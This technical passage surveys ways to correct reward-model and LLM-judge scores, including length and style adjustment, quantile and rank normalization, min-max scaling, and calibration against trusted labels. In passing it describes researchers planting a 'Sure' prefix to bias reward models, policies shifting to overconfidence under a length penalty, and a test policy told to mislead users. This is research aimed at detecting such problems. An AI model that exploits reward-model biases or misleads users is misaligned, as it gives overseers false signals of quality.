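The same error can affect comparisons between policies. If one policy wrote the shorter answer to each prompt and another wrote the longer one, the correction would turn a tie into a half-point lead for the first. Giving both policies the same prompts doesn't prevent this, because the slope comes from differences between the prompts. The direction for the mathematics test avoids the problem because Fein and colleagues built it from long and short answers to the same questions.

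### Choosing the correction for each dataset

A developer may not know in advance which features a reward model overrates. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, prepare corrections for a list of attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), then choose among them for each new dataset. For each attribute they find a direction C in the activations that varies with it, and change the weights of the last layer:

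w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

With λ = 1 and C = p, this gives exactly the same scores as removing p from the activations. For each attribute, BiasReducer sets λ to the value that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes without using preference labels, based on how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and how much each correction would change the scores.

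Across five reward models, the version that combines several corrections raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. These benchmarks focus on bias, and Arena-StyleConflict consists of pairs in which human preferences conflict with style. A reward model can gain accuracy on such pairs by penalising style, even if it would then misjudge pairs in which the more polished answer is better. The limit on lost accuracy partly guards against this. But a feature's strong effect on scores may be justified, and neither ranking can distinguish a justified effect from a bias.

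### When style carries quality

In the toy example from the start, score = 0.5 × quality + 0.5 × style, and policy A's style always equals its quality. A's three outputs score 1, 2 and 3 at styles 1, 2 and 3, so the usual score for each style is the output's own score. Subtracting it leaves 0 for all three, which removes the bias but also removes all the information about quality.

An adjustment can also create a bias between policies. Suppose a new policy has the same quality as A on every prompt (1, 2 and 3), but its style is always 2 points higher. Its outputs score 2, 3 and 4, so it leads A by one undeserved point. A regression like Arena's fits a strength for each policy and one coefficient for style. Within each policy, the score is one point higher for each extra point of style, so the coefficient is 1. Adjusting for the 2-point difference in style subtracts 2 from the new policy's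 lead, which puts A ahead by one undeserved point.

The right coefficient is 0.5, the weight the reward model gives style. The regression's estimate is twice that because better outputs also have more style, so the style coefficient includes part of the effect of quality. LMSYS acknowledges this limitation and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better.

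Arena's votes come from people, so its style control removes people's own preference for length and formatting. An automated scorer meant to predict those preferences needs a smaller correction, which removes only the extent to which its scores favor length more than people do. Estimating that excess requires trusted labels, and a calibration fitted to those labels can include length as an input.

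### Features that nobody listed

An adjustment corrects only for the features it includes. Before Arena added emojis and tone to its adjustment, a cheerful model kept whatever advantage its cheerfulness gave it, except for any part that correlated with length or formatting. Some features, such as resemblance to a particular language model's writing, are also hard to define or isolate.

Removing one feature can even increase the effect of another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B with a length penalty:

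adjusted score = score − λ × tokens / 100

With λ at 4 or 8, the answers became shorter, as intended. They also became overconfident, and accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions but not on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change during training, so the penalty caused both problems.

Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of outputs can't establish that the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that works, one that shifts the problem to another feature and one that goes too far can all produce the same results on such a set, even if the true quality of every output is known. The three corrections differ on the outputs of the policy that later trains against the corrected score. None of 30 published works on such corrections reported the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart.

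### Better at equal length

Leaderboard maintainers may still reasonably compare models at equal length, because users can often get a shorter answer by asking for one, and a ranking that rewards length gives developers a reason to pad answers. LMSYS describes an accurate but terse model A and a less accurate model B that writes long, well-formatted answers. Readers who care mainly about accuracy would want to know that A ranks higher once length and formatting are equal.

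The regression predicts how people would vote if the lengths matched, assuming nothing else about the answers would change. This is a different question from which model is better, because it concerns answers that the models didn't write. In practice, B might drop the padding when asked to be brief, or it might drop the reasoning that made its answers correct. A direct test would be to request answers of the same length from both models and compare them. But a policy includes its prompt, so this would compare two new policies.

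Suppose model A wins 45% of comparisons with model B when answers are judged as written, and an estimated 55% at equal length. Someone who shares the voters' tastes and will use the models as they are should choose B. A developer who plans to limit both models to 200 words has some reason to prefer A, but should test the shortened answers first.

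## Replacing scores with quantiles or ranks

Another family of corrections replaces each score with its rank or quantile among the scores of other outputs to the same prompt. Unlike adjusting for style, this doesn't require a list of features or a way to decide how much credit each one deserves. It also removes arbitrary units and zero points, which helps with several kinds of training and selection. Whether it helps to compare policies depends on where the other outputs come from.

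### The quantile score

Choose a reference policy, and let r(x, y) be the score of output y to prompt x. The quantile score of y is

q(x, y) = P(r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y))

where y′ is a random output of the reference policy to the same prompt. If 80% of the reference policy's outputs score no higher than y, then q is 0.8. In practice, developers draw a sample of reference outputs and count.

q depends only on the order of a prompt's scores, so it stays the same if we add 10 to all of them, double them or apply any other strictly increasing transformation. The transformation can differ between prompts, so the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores doesn't affect q.

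If ties are rare, the reference policy's own quantile scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For example, a random reference output has a 30% chance of a quantile score of at most 0.3, because the outputs with those scores are the lowest-scoring 30%. The same reasoning works for any other number between 0 and 1. The reference policy's average quantile score is therefore 0.5 on every prompt, whichever reward model is used.

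For any other policy, the average quantile score is the probability that one of its outputs scores at least as high as a reference output to the same prompt. This is a win rate, with the reward model as the judge. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) counts a tie as half a win, so that two identical policies get 0.5 even if many scores tie. The paper calls the result a calibrated reward, but it is computed without trusted labels, so it can't show how good the reference policy's outputs are.

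### Why developers use it

InfAlign is a method for training policies that developers will use with best-of-N. It tries to maximize the probability that the best of N outputs from the new policy beats the best of N from the reference policy, with a penalty for moving far from the reference policy. Quantile scores make this easier because best-of-N changes an output's probability by a factor that depends only on N and on the output's quantile among the policy's own outputs:

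factor = N × q^(N − 1)

Best-of-4 sampling makes the median output half as likely and the best output four times as likely. The formula is the same for every prompt and reward model. Balashankar and colleagues could therefore use a simple simulated policy to find which function of the quantile q works best as a reward, then train real policies with it. For best-of-4 they chose e^(10q), which gives an output at quantile 0.9 about 55 times the reward of the median output. Training then concentrates on the top outputs, which best-of-4 tends to pick.

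They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with 100 reference outputs per prompt. Its best-of-4 win rate was higher than the best competing method's by up to 3% for helpful dialogue and up to 8% for summaries. A larger PaLM 2 reward model decided which output won. It agreed with human preferences on 76% to 78% of pairs, so some of the gain could reflect biases it shared with the smaller reward model used in training.

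Quantile scores solve a different problem for Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. When training maximizes the score minus a penalty of strength β for leaving the reference policy, the best possible policy has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's outputs. Rare outputs with very high scores dominate this average, which makes it almost impossible to estimate. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take more than 10^40 outputs per prompt. Popular methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) avoid the problem by training on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, so that Z(x) cancels.

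When quantile scores replace r, the scores of the reference policy's outputs are uniformly distributed, and Z is β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. Because Z is known, a policy can learn from single scored outputs. At β = 0.1, training starts by raising the probability of outputs with quantile scores above 0.77 and lowering the probability of the rest.

On LeetCode programming problems, a Llama model trained this way passed 32.7% of test cases on average, compared with 30.2% after DPO and 20.9% before either kind of training. Its best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 50.6%, against 49.2% for the strongest competing method on the same dataset. A Mistral model showed little or no advantage over the strongest competitor. These results show that quantile scores work as a training signal, but not how much the quantiles themselves contributed, because the competing methods differed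 in other ways too.

Adaptive best-of-N uses quantiles to decide when to stop drawing outputs. The method draws a first batch, then draws a second one only if the expected improvement justifies the cost. A gain of 0.5 points may be large for one reward model and tiny for another, so Jacobson and colleagues measure improvement in quantile scores, with the policy's own outputs as the reference. If the best output so far has quantile u, the expected gain from N more outputs is

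N / (N + 1) − u + u^(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Drawing ten more outputs raises the best quantile by an average of 0.038 if the best so far, u, is 0.9, and by 0.0005 if u is 0.99. A developer who requires an average gain of at least 0.001 per output needs 0.01 from the batch, so drawing it is worthwhile only in the first case. This threshold is in quantiles, so the developer can use it with any reward model.

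Jacobson and colleagues simulated the method on 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt collection. When waiting time carried no penalty, the method matched the average quantile of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer outputs. With the true quantiles, it would have needed 25.0% fewer. The simulation measured success by the reward model's own scores, so it doesn't show whether the selected outputs were better by a trusted label.

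### Normalizing within a group

Current reinforcement learning often rescales scores without a fixed reference policy. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the current policy writes a group of outputs to one prompt, and each output gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. *EmoReward* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constant added to every score in the group cancels exactly. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number also has almost no effect.

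A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, replace the scores with ranks. They convert each output's rank to (rank − 0.5) / group size, then take the value at that quantile of a standard normal distribution. Two groups of three outputs show how the methods differ:

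| Method | Advantages for scores 1, 2, 3 | Advantages for scores 1, 2, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | −1, 0, 1 | −10, −9, 19 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −0.74, −0.67, 1.41 |
| Use ranks | −0.97, 0, 0.97 | −0.97, 0, 0.97 |

All three methods erase the group's average. Dividing by the standard deviation also erases the overall spread, so scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 produce the same advantages as 1, 2 and 3. If the outputs are equally good, those tiny differences are noise, but training still gives them full weight. Ranks also erase the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. This limits the damage if the score of 30 is the reward model's mistake, but it discards useful information if that output really is outstanding. In a group of eight, the largest possible advantage is 2.65 with standardized scores and 1.53 with ranks.

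Quantiles and ranks are useful when scores have no common scale across prompts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, trains software-writing policies partly on their own comparisons between several attempts at a task. It groups attempts by task and outcome, fits Bradley–Terry scores to the comparisons within each group, and then standardizes those scores within the group. Quantile scores from a fixed reference policy can serve a similar purpose. In a test by Balashankar and colleagues, using these scores gave single-output win rates similar to those of a version of GRPO with the same number of outputs per prompt.

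Normalized scores can't measure a policy's progress because their average is always zero. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) normalized scores to train policies with several reward models on a common scale, subtracting the mean of each training batch and dividing by its standard deviation. To measure the policies' improvement, it used the average score from a separate ground-truth reward model, without normalizing it for each policy.

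### Own outputs or a shared reference

Two similar ways of computing quantile scores measure different things. One scales each policy's scores by that policy's own outputs, and the other scales all policies' scores by the outputs of a single reference policy.

Suppose three policies each have three equally likely outputs to a prompt. Policy P's outputs score 1, 2 and 3, Q's score 3, 4 and 5, and R's score 30, 40 and 50. Suppose also that the reward model is perfect, so that these numbers are the true quality. The average quantile scores are:

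| Policy | Raw average | Scaled by its own outputs | Scaled by P's outputs | Scaled by Q's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| Q | 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| R | 40 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a policy has three equally likely outputs with distinct scores. If we replace each score with its quantile among that policy's own scores, the worst output gets 1/3, the middle one 2/3 and the best one 1. The average is 2/3 however good or bad the outputs are. With many possible outputs and few ties, the average is close to 1/2. A chart of this average during training would be flat even if the policy improved enormously.

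This scaling removes a reward model's constant bias towards one policy, which might be a reason to choose it, but it also removes every real difference in average quality between policies. It would give the right answer only if the policies were equally good, and whether they are is usually what the comparison is meant to find out.

Using P's outputs as a shared reference preserves the difference between P and Q. But all of Q's outputs score at least as high as P's best, so Q already gets the maximum and R can't exceed it. With Q's outputs as the reference, all three policies get different averages, though two of P's three outputs now tie at 0 and R is still at the maximum.

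Saturation is a practical problem in training because training is meant to move the policy away from its starting point. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that quantile scores become less informative once a policy improves far beyond the reference policy, and they suggest periodically replacing the reference policy with a newer version. This restores the training signal but changes the scale. If Q replaces P as the reference, Q's average quantile score falls from 1 to 2/3 although Q hasn't changed.

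### Wrongly ordered outputs stay wrongly ordered

The reward model in the worked example was perfect, but the toy reward model from earlier gives half its weight to style. It scores policies A and B equally, although A's quality is one point higher. If we treat each policy's three outputs as possible outputs to one prompt, A and B will also get the same average quantile score under any shared reference policy, so the quantile scores don't show that A's quality is higher.

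A stronger bias can put outputs in the wrong order. If B's style is always quality plus 3, its output of quality 1 scores 2.5, while A's output of quality 2 scores 2. With a shared reference policy, both scores go through the same non-decreasing transformation, so they can become tied, but A's output can never move ahead. Scaling each policy's scores by its own outputs could change the order, because the transformation differs between policies, but it would also give both policies the same average.

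Some experimental results suggest that quantile scores reduce bias. Balashankar and colleagues added the word "Sure" to the start of preferred outputs in their helpfulness training data, so that reward models would learn to favour it. On test pairs in which the rejected output began with "Sure", calibrated reward models picked the better output more often than uncalibrated ones. A change of scale alone can't explain this, because exact quantile scores never reverse the order of two outputs to the same prompt. The researchers also describe training calibrated reward models, so the benefit may have come from the additional training.

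Matrenok and colleagues likewise found less length bias in policies trained with their method than in those trained with DPO. But they found a similar improvement with REBEL, which uses differences between raw scores. They suspect that both methods benefited from a reward model trained to counteract length bias, and that DPO lost this benefit by converting the scores to preferences.

### Losing the size of a lead

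Quantile scores preserve the order of outputs but can change the order of policies' averages. Suppose the reference is again P's outputs, which score 1, 2 and 3. One policy always scores 3, and another scores 0 two-thirds of the time and 30 the rest of the time. The second policy has the higher raw average (10 versus 3), but the first has the higher average quantile score (1 versus 1/3).

The raw averages are the better guide if each point of score represents the same amount of quality, so that one outstanding output can make up for two bad ones. Bradley–Terry scores don't guarantee that points are equal in this way, because a difference in score predicts how often people will prefer one output, not how much better it is. If we replaced each score with log(1 + score), which preserves the order of all outputs, the first policy would lead on the transformed averages too, by 1.39 to 1.14. The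 average quantile scores would stay the same, because they depend only on the order.

Comparing two policies through a shared reference can also give a different result from comparing them directly. With P as the reference, a policy that always scores 2.5 has an average quantile of 0.67, while one that scores 0 a third of the time and 2.6 otherwise has an average of 0.44. Yet the second policy would win two thirds of direct comparisons. No reference output scores between 2.5 and 2.6, so both scores get the same quantile.

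Adaptive best-of-N loses similar information. Moving from the median output to one at quantile 0.95 gains almost nothing on a prompt whose outputs are all about equally good, but it may gain a lot on a prompt with a few excellent outputs. Both count as an improvement of 0.45 in quantile. If we ignore waiting time and errors in estimating quantiles, the method draws a second batch when the first was unlucky, whether or not the prompt has much better outputs.

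### Few reference outputs

Developers have to estimate quantiles from a limited number of reference outputs. With n of them, the standard error is

√(q × (1 − q) / n)

For an output at the median, the standard error of the quantile score is 0.11 with 20 reference outputs and 0.05 with 100. The actual error may be larger for another output to the same prompt. With 100 reference outputs, a bound that Balashankar and colleagues use gives at least a 95% chance that every quantile score for the prompt is within 0.14 of its true value.

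These errors have little effect on a policy's average over many prompts, because each estimate is right on average. Even one reference output per prompt is then enough, as in an ordinary win rate against a fixed opponent. The errors matter more for decisions about single outputs and for rewards that rise steeply with q. With a reward of e^(10q), overestimating q by 0.05 raises the reward by 65%.

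High quantiles are especially hard to tell apart. An output whose true quantile is 0.99 has an 82% chance of scoring at least as high as all 20 reference outputs, and an output at 0.999 has a 98% chance, so both would usually get a quantile score of 1.

The number of reference outputs a developer needs also depends on the source of the training data. When Matrenok and colleagues trained on the reference policy's own outputs, performance kept rising as they used more reference outputs to estimate the quantiles. When they trained on outputs from a stronger model, one or three were enough. The stronger model's outputs mostly scored in the upper tail of the reference distribution, where reference outputs are so sparse that drawing a few more adds little precision.

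Adaptive best-of-N uses the first batch both to find the best output and to set the scale for judging it. Simple counting would give the best of four outputs a quantile score of 1, although its true quantile averages 0.8. Jacobson and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores, but this still overestimated the best output's quantile, which would make the method stop too early. They therefore trained another model on data from other prompts to correct the estimate. Estimation error still accounts for the difference between the 10.1% saving they achieved and the 25.0% that was possible.

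### Ties

Scorers that use only a few values, such as unit tests or Landesberg's judge, often produce ties. With ties, the quantile scores are no longer uniform, and their meaning depends heavily on the prompt.

Suppose a reference policy fails a hard programming task 70% of the time and an easy one 10% of the time. Under the definition above, an output that fails gets 0.7 on the hard task and 0.1 on the easy one, while an output that passes gets 1 on both. Counting ties as half a win changes the scores for failing to 0.35 and 0.05, and the scores for passing to 0.85 and 0.55. This restores the reference policy's average to 0.5 on each task, but a pass now scores higher on the hard task than on the easy one.

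That may be what a developer wants, since passing a hard task is more impressive. But if the goal is to pass as many tasks as possible, the raw result is the better measure. Jacobson and colleagues likewise note that quantile scores optimize performance relative to other outputs on each prompt, whereas raw scores optimize average accuracy. The simple formula for Z also fails when scores take only a few values, so Matrenok and colleagues propose estimating how often each value occurs instead.

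The rule for counting ties can affect saturation. In the worked example, Q's worst output ties with P's best. Counting this tie as half a win lowers Q's average from 1 to 0.94 and puts Q slightly behind R, although the difference still doesn't measure the size of R's lead.

### Scaling by the best and worst in a set

Min-max scaling is another common way to put scores on a range from 0 to 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

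Min-max scaling preserves the relative size of the gaps between scores, but the two most extreme scores determine the whole scale. This is harmless if only the order of the scores matters afterwards. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applies it to each reward model's scores for outputs pooled from several language models, then records only which of two outputs scored higher, so the raw scores would have given the same result.

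Scaling each group of training runs separately causes the same problem as scaling each policy by its own outputs. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compares runs that use different reward systems, and scales the rewards separately for each combination of reward system and range of computing budgets. The highest reward in each group becomes 1 and the lowest 0, however good the policies are. Runs within a group can be ranked by their scaled rewards, but comparing the reward systems requires a common measure. The paper therefore also reports accuracy where it is available.

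If the scale depends on a chosen set of policies, adding a contestant changes everyone's score. Suppose policies J, K and L take two tests, and we average their scaled scores:

| Policy | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average scaled score | After M joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 6 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| K | 4 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| L | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 22 | 3 | not in the set | 0.67 |

J leads K overall at first. M's score of 22 on the first test then compresses the other scores on that test, shrinking J's lead over K there from 0.5 to 0.1. K's lead on the second test stays the same, so K overtakes J overall even though neither policy has changed.

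Fixing the two ends of the scale in advance avoids this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scale for combining benchmark results on which one reference model gets 0 and a stronger one gets 1. Scores can go below 0 or above 1, so the scale doesn't saturate. If P and Q from the worked example marked the two ends, R's average of 40 would become 19. This preserves the size of R's lead, which is useful only if the gaps between raw scores are meaningful. The Beam developers replaced the upper reference model with stronger ones as their work progressed, and warn that combined scores are directly comparable only if they use the same reference models.

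### When quantile scores are sound

Quantile scores work well as a training reward when the reward model orders outputs correctly and the reference policy is still close enough to provide a useful scale. They can also make some problems much simpler, such as training a policy for the best of k outputs. This normally requires knowing the distribution of scores under the optimal policy, which is the policy developers are trying to find. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) shows that quantile scores remove this difficulty. The only quantities that depend on the prompt are then the reference quantiles, which developers can estimate once from a stored set of outputs.

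When one policy's outputs to one prompt are compared, the output with the highest raw score also has the highest exact quantile, so quantiles are useful only for deciding whether to draw more outputs. Quantiles can make selection across many prompts worse, because each prompt's reference outputs span the same range of quantiles even if some prompts have much better outputs than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that selection on HelpSteer got worse in this way when they removed each prompt's average score.

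Quantile scores can be used to rank policies if all the policies answer the same prompts and are scored against the same reference policy. The result is a win rate against the reference policy as judged by the reward model, so it includes any bias the reward model has. Reporting how many outputs reach the maximum score also helps. If most outputs from both policies reach it, the reference policy is too weak to separate them, and a stronger reference or a direct comparison would be more informative.

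Quantiles and ranks can't support a claim about absolute quality, such as that a policy is good enough to release. A policy could beat the reference policy on 90% of prompts and still answer most of them incorrectly if the reference policy's answers were even worse.

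## Checking scores against trusted labels, one policy at a time

Length adjustments and quantile scores use only the scores, so neither can show how good a policy is. Measuring that requires trusted labels. Labelling every output would make the scorer unnecessary, so developers label a small sample, learn from it how scores relate to quality, and apply the result to all the other outputs. If the labelled sample comes from one policy and the other outputs come from a different one, that relation may not hold.

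### The mean residual test

Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, starts with a base policy. A judge scores all of the policy's outputs, and the developer gets trusted labels for a random sample of them, usually 5% to 25%. The developer uses this sample to fit a calibration function f, which turns a score into an expected label.

The simplest f comes from isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function closest to the labels. Suppose outputs that score 60, 70, 80 and 90 have labels of 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. The labels for 70 and 80 are in the wrong order, so the regression predicts their average, 0.6, for both, and keeps 0.4 and 0.9 for the other two. The predictions have the same average as the labels.

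A more flexible version fits a smooth function of score and length, ranks the outputs by the result, and runs the isotonic regression on the ranks. A score of 90 can then predict lower quality for a long answer than for a short one. The labels determine how much credit length deserves, which developers had to guess in the length adjustments described earlier.

Next, a new policy answers the same prompts, the judge scores its outputs, and f converts the scores into predicted labels. Their average is the policy's predicted value. To check it, the developer labels a small sample of the new policy's outputs and computes, for each one,

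residual = trusted label − f(score, length)

Averaging this equation over all of the policy's outputs and rearranging it gives

true value = predicted value + mean residual

The identity needs no assumptions about the judge or the policy, so the calibration transports if and only if the mean residual is zero. Developers can check this by using a t-test to see whether the mean residual in the labelled sample is further from zero than chance would explain.

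In the toy example, the calibration fitted on policy A rates each of policy B's outputs one point too high, so every residual is −1. Adding −1 to B's predicted value of 2 gives the true value, 1.

If a policy fails the test, Landesberg and Narayan recommend fitting a new calibration on its own labels or making no claim about its level. Adding the mean residual to the predicted value would fix the average, but not the errors at particular scores. They also advise against level claims when f is flat at the ends and more than 5% of a policy's scores lie outside the range of the labelled ones. Isotonic regression has no labels to fit outside that range, so it extends the value from the nearest end.

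### Five policies and 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt. The other four were a clone that differed only in its random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and Llama 3.3 70B with instructions to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, provided trusted labels for every output, so the researchers could compare estimates from small labelled samples with the averages of all the trusted labels.

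| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order | Typical error in a policy's value (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Calibration on score | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Calibration on score and length | 94.4% | 0.026 |

These are averages over several sample sizes and labelled shares, and the last column leaves out the deliberately unhelpful policy. Calibration reduced the error in levels by about 70% but improved the ranking only slightly, and most of the ranking improvement came from including length. The ranking test was also fairly easy. Of the ten pairs that five policies form, four include the unhelpful policy, and another compares the base policy with its clone, where the "right" order depends on chance differences in the labels. That leaves five informative pairs, and the gain from 90.9% to 94.4% amounts to about a third of a pair.

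In 50 repetitions, the raw scores' 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error was only about 0.005, so an interval around a score that was off by 0.083 had almost no chance of including it.

Calibration needs wider intervals because f itself is uncertain. Intervals widened by a simple formula contained the true value about 85% of the time. Coverage reached roughly 95% when the researchers refitted f on thousands of resampled versions of the data and corrected each estimate with the mean residual of the labelled outputs.

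In the residual test, the base policy's calibration also worked for the clone, the policy with a different prompt, and the larger model. It failed for the unhelpful policy, whose mean residual was −0.31, meaning its calibrated scores were too high by almost a third of the scale on average. This error did not change the unhelpful policy's rank because the other policies were so much better.

### What a pass is worth

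The three passes support reusing a calibration after ordinary changes to a policy. Neither a new system prompt nor a model nearly six times larger produced a detectable error. The one policy for which reuse would have been badly wrong failed the test.

But this evidence covers only three closely related policies. Two used the same model as the base policy, and the third used another Llama model. The clone's outputs differed from the base policy's only in the random draws, so its pass shows only that the procedure works. No policy used a model from another developer, whose outputs would likely differ more in style.

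The trusted label also came from a language model. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano come from the same company and received identical grading instructions. If both overrate confident answers, the residuals won't show it. The experiment is good evidence that a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's scores, but weaker evidence that they can predict people's ratings.

A mean residual of zero can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose the low-scoring half of a policy's outputs is 0.1 better than predicted, and the high-scoring half is 0.1 worse. The predicted average is right, but a developer who keeps only the high-scoring outputs will get outputs 0.1 worse than predicted. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in ten bands of scores when this matters.

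Even a useless judge can pass if the policies are equally good. If the scores were random, f would predict the base policy's average label for every output, and any policy with the same average quality would have a mean residual of zero. A second experiment by Landesberg and Narayan comes close to this case. GPT-4o mini judged programs that five policies wrote for 257 problems. Unit tests provided the trusted labels, and the calibration was fitted on GPT-4o's programs. The last column below adds the residual back to recover the predicted value.

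| Policy | Programs that passed the tests | Mean residual | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (base) | 87.4% | | |
| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | not significant | |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 87.4% | not significant | |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | 87.4% |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −0.280 | 84.0% |

GPT-4o mini was judging its own programs, and Landesberg and Narayan attribute its residual to self-preference or a similar bias. The identity suggests a simpler explanation, that the judge can't tell good programs from bad ones. The predicted value for GPT-4o mini equals the base policy's pass rate, so the calibrated scores showed no difference between the two policies. Such a judge would produce this result no matter who wrote the programs. The buggy policy also supports this explanation, because the calibrated scores showed only 3.4 points of a 31.4-point gap. The two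 policies that passed the residual test were about as good as the base policy, so they would have passed with almost any judge.

The residual of −0.065 is still a real error, and anyone who relied on the calibration would have overrated GPT-4o mini. Showing that self-preference caused the error would require having an unrelated judge of similar skill score the same programs.

### Correcting for a judge's error rates

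A different correction works for judges that only accept or reject outputs. It comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to LLM judges.

The judge's sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. Suppose these are 90% and 70%, and half of a policy's outputs are good. The judge accepts 45% of all outputs correctly and another 15% by mistake, for a total of 60%. In general,

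share accepted = share good × sensitivity + share bad × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the share of good outputs gives

share good = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%, as it should be. Without the correction, this judge would overrate every policy with less than 75% good outputs and underrate every policy with more.

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the other quantities.

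Developers estimate the two rates from labelled outputs and apply them to unlabelled ones, so the rates have to be the same for both. This requirement is measurement invariance for a judge with two possible scores. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that developers use the same judge and instructions throughout. They acknowledge that differences in length or style could make the rates differ, and suggest estimating separate rates for short and long outputs.

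The judge's error rates differ between toy policies A and B. Suppose an output is good if its quality is at least 2, and the judge accepts it if its score is at least 2. The judge makes no mistakes on A's outputs. On B's, it accepts the one good output but also one of the two bad ones, so its specificity is only 50%. Correcting B's acceptance rate with A's error rates leaves the estimated share of good outputs at two thirds, while using B's own error rates gives the true share, one third.

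Lee and colleagues tested the correction on the win rates of six models in Chatbot Arena, with people's votes as labels and GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. However, the labelled comparisons were a random sample of the same comparisons used to estimate the win rates. The test therefore confirms that the formula works with the right error rates, but doesn't show whether error rates measured on one policy apply to another.

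### When the share of good outputs changes

The error-rate correction relies on measurement invariance, while Causal Judge Evaluation relies on prediction invariance, at least on average. The earlier example of a noisy but unbiased scorer showed that the two generally can't both hold when policies differ in quality.

Take the judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and a base policy with 50% good outputs. Of the outputs that the judge accepts, 75% are good, and of those it rejects, 12.5% are. A calibration fitted on the base policy learns these two numbers. Now suppose a better policy has 80% good outputs, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge accepts 78% of them, so the calibration predicts

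0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 61%

This is 19 points too low, although the judge is not biased toward either policy. The error-rate correction gives (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 80%, which is right.

Landesberg and Narayan found the same weakness in their own method. They used 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, in which people had preferred the first answer about half the time, and varied the share of first-answer wins in the labelled sample. The calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low when that share was 30% and 0.14 too high when it was 70%. The error-rate correction was within 0.007 of the truth on average.

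The error-rate correction is less precise than the calibration, however. When the labelled sample had the same mix as the rest, a typical 95% interval was ±0.015 with the calibration and ±0.136 with the error-rate correction. The correction is less precise partly because it reduces the judge's continuous scores to yes or no, which discards information, and partly because it divides by a J of about 0.4.

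Developers comparing policies are usually looking for a shift in quality, so a calibration fitted on one policy tends to understate how much better or worse the others are. A failed residual test also doesn't identify the cause. The unhelpful policy's −0.31 may reflect a style that the judge scores too highly, but a noisy judge would also overrate a policy that is much worse than the base, whatever its style.

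### Using each policy's own labels

A developer who has labelled some of a new policy's outputs for the residual test can also use those labels in the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this. The simplest, prediction-powered inference, adds the mean residual from the labelled outputs to the judge's average verdict on the unlabelled ones. This is the identity from the residual test, with the raw verdict as the prediction. The estimate is right on average for any judge, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of that policy's outputs.

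A refinement named PPI++ decides how much weight the judge deserves:

estimate = average label + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled outputs − judge's average on labelled outputs)

If the judge happens to score the labelled outputs higher than average, they are probably better than average too, so the formula lowers the estimate. PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the variance. If the judge's scores are random, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels. The error-rate correction lacks this safeguard because it divides by J, which is also close to zero when the scores are random.

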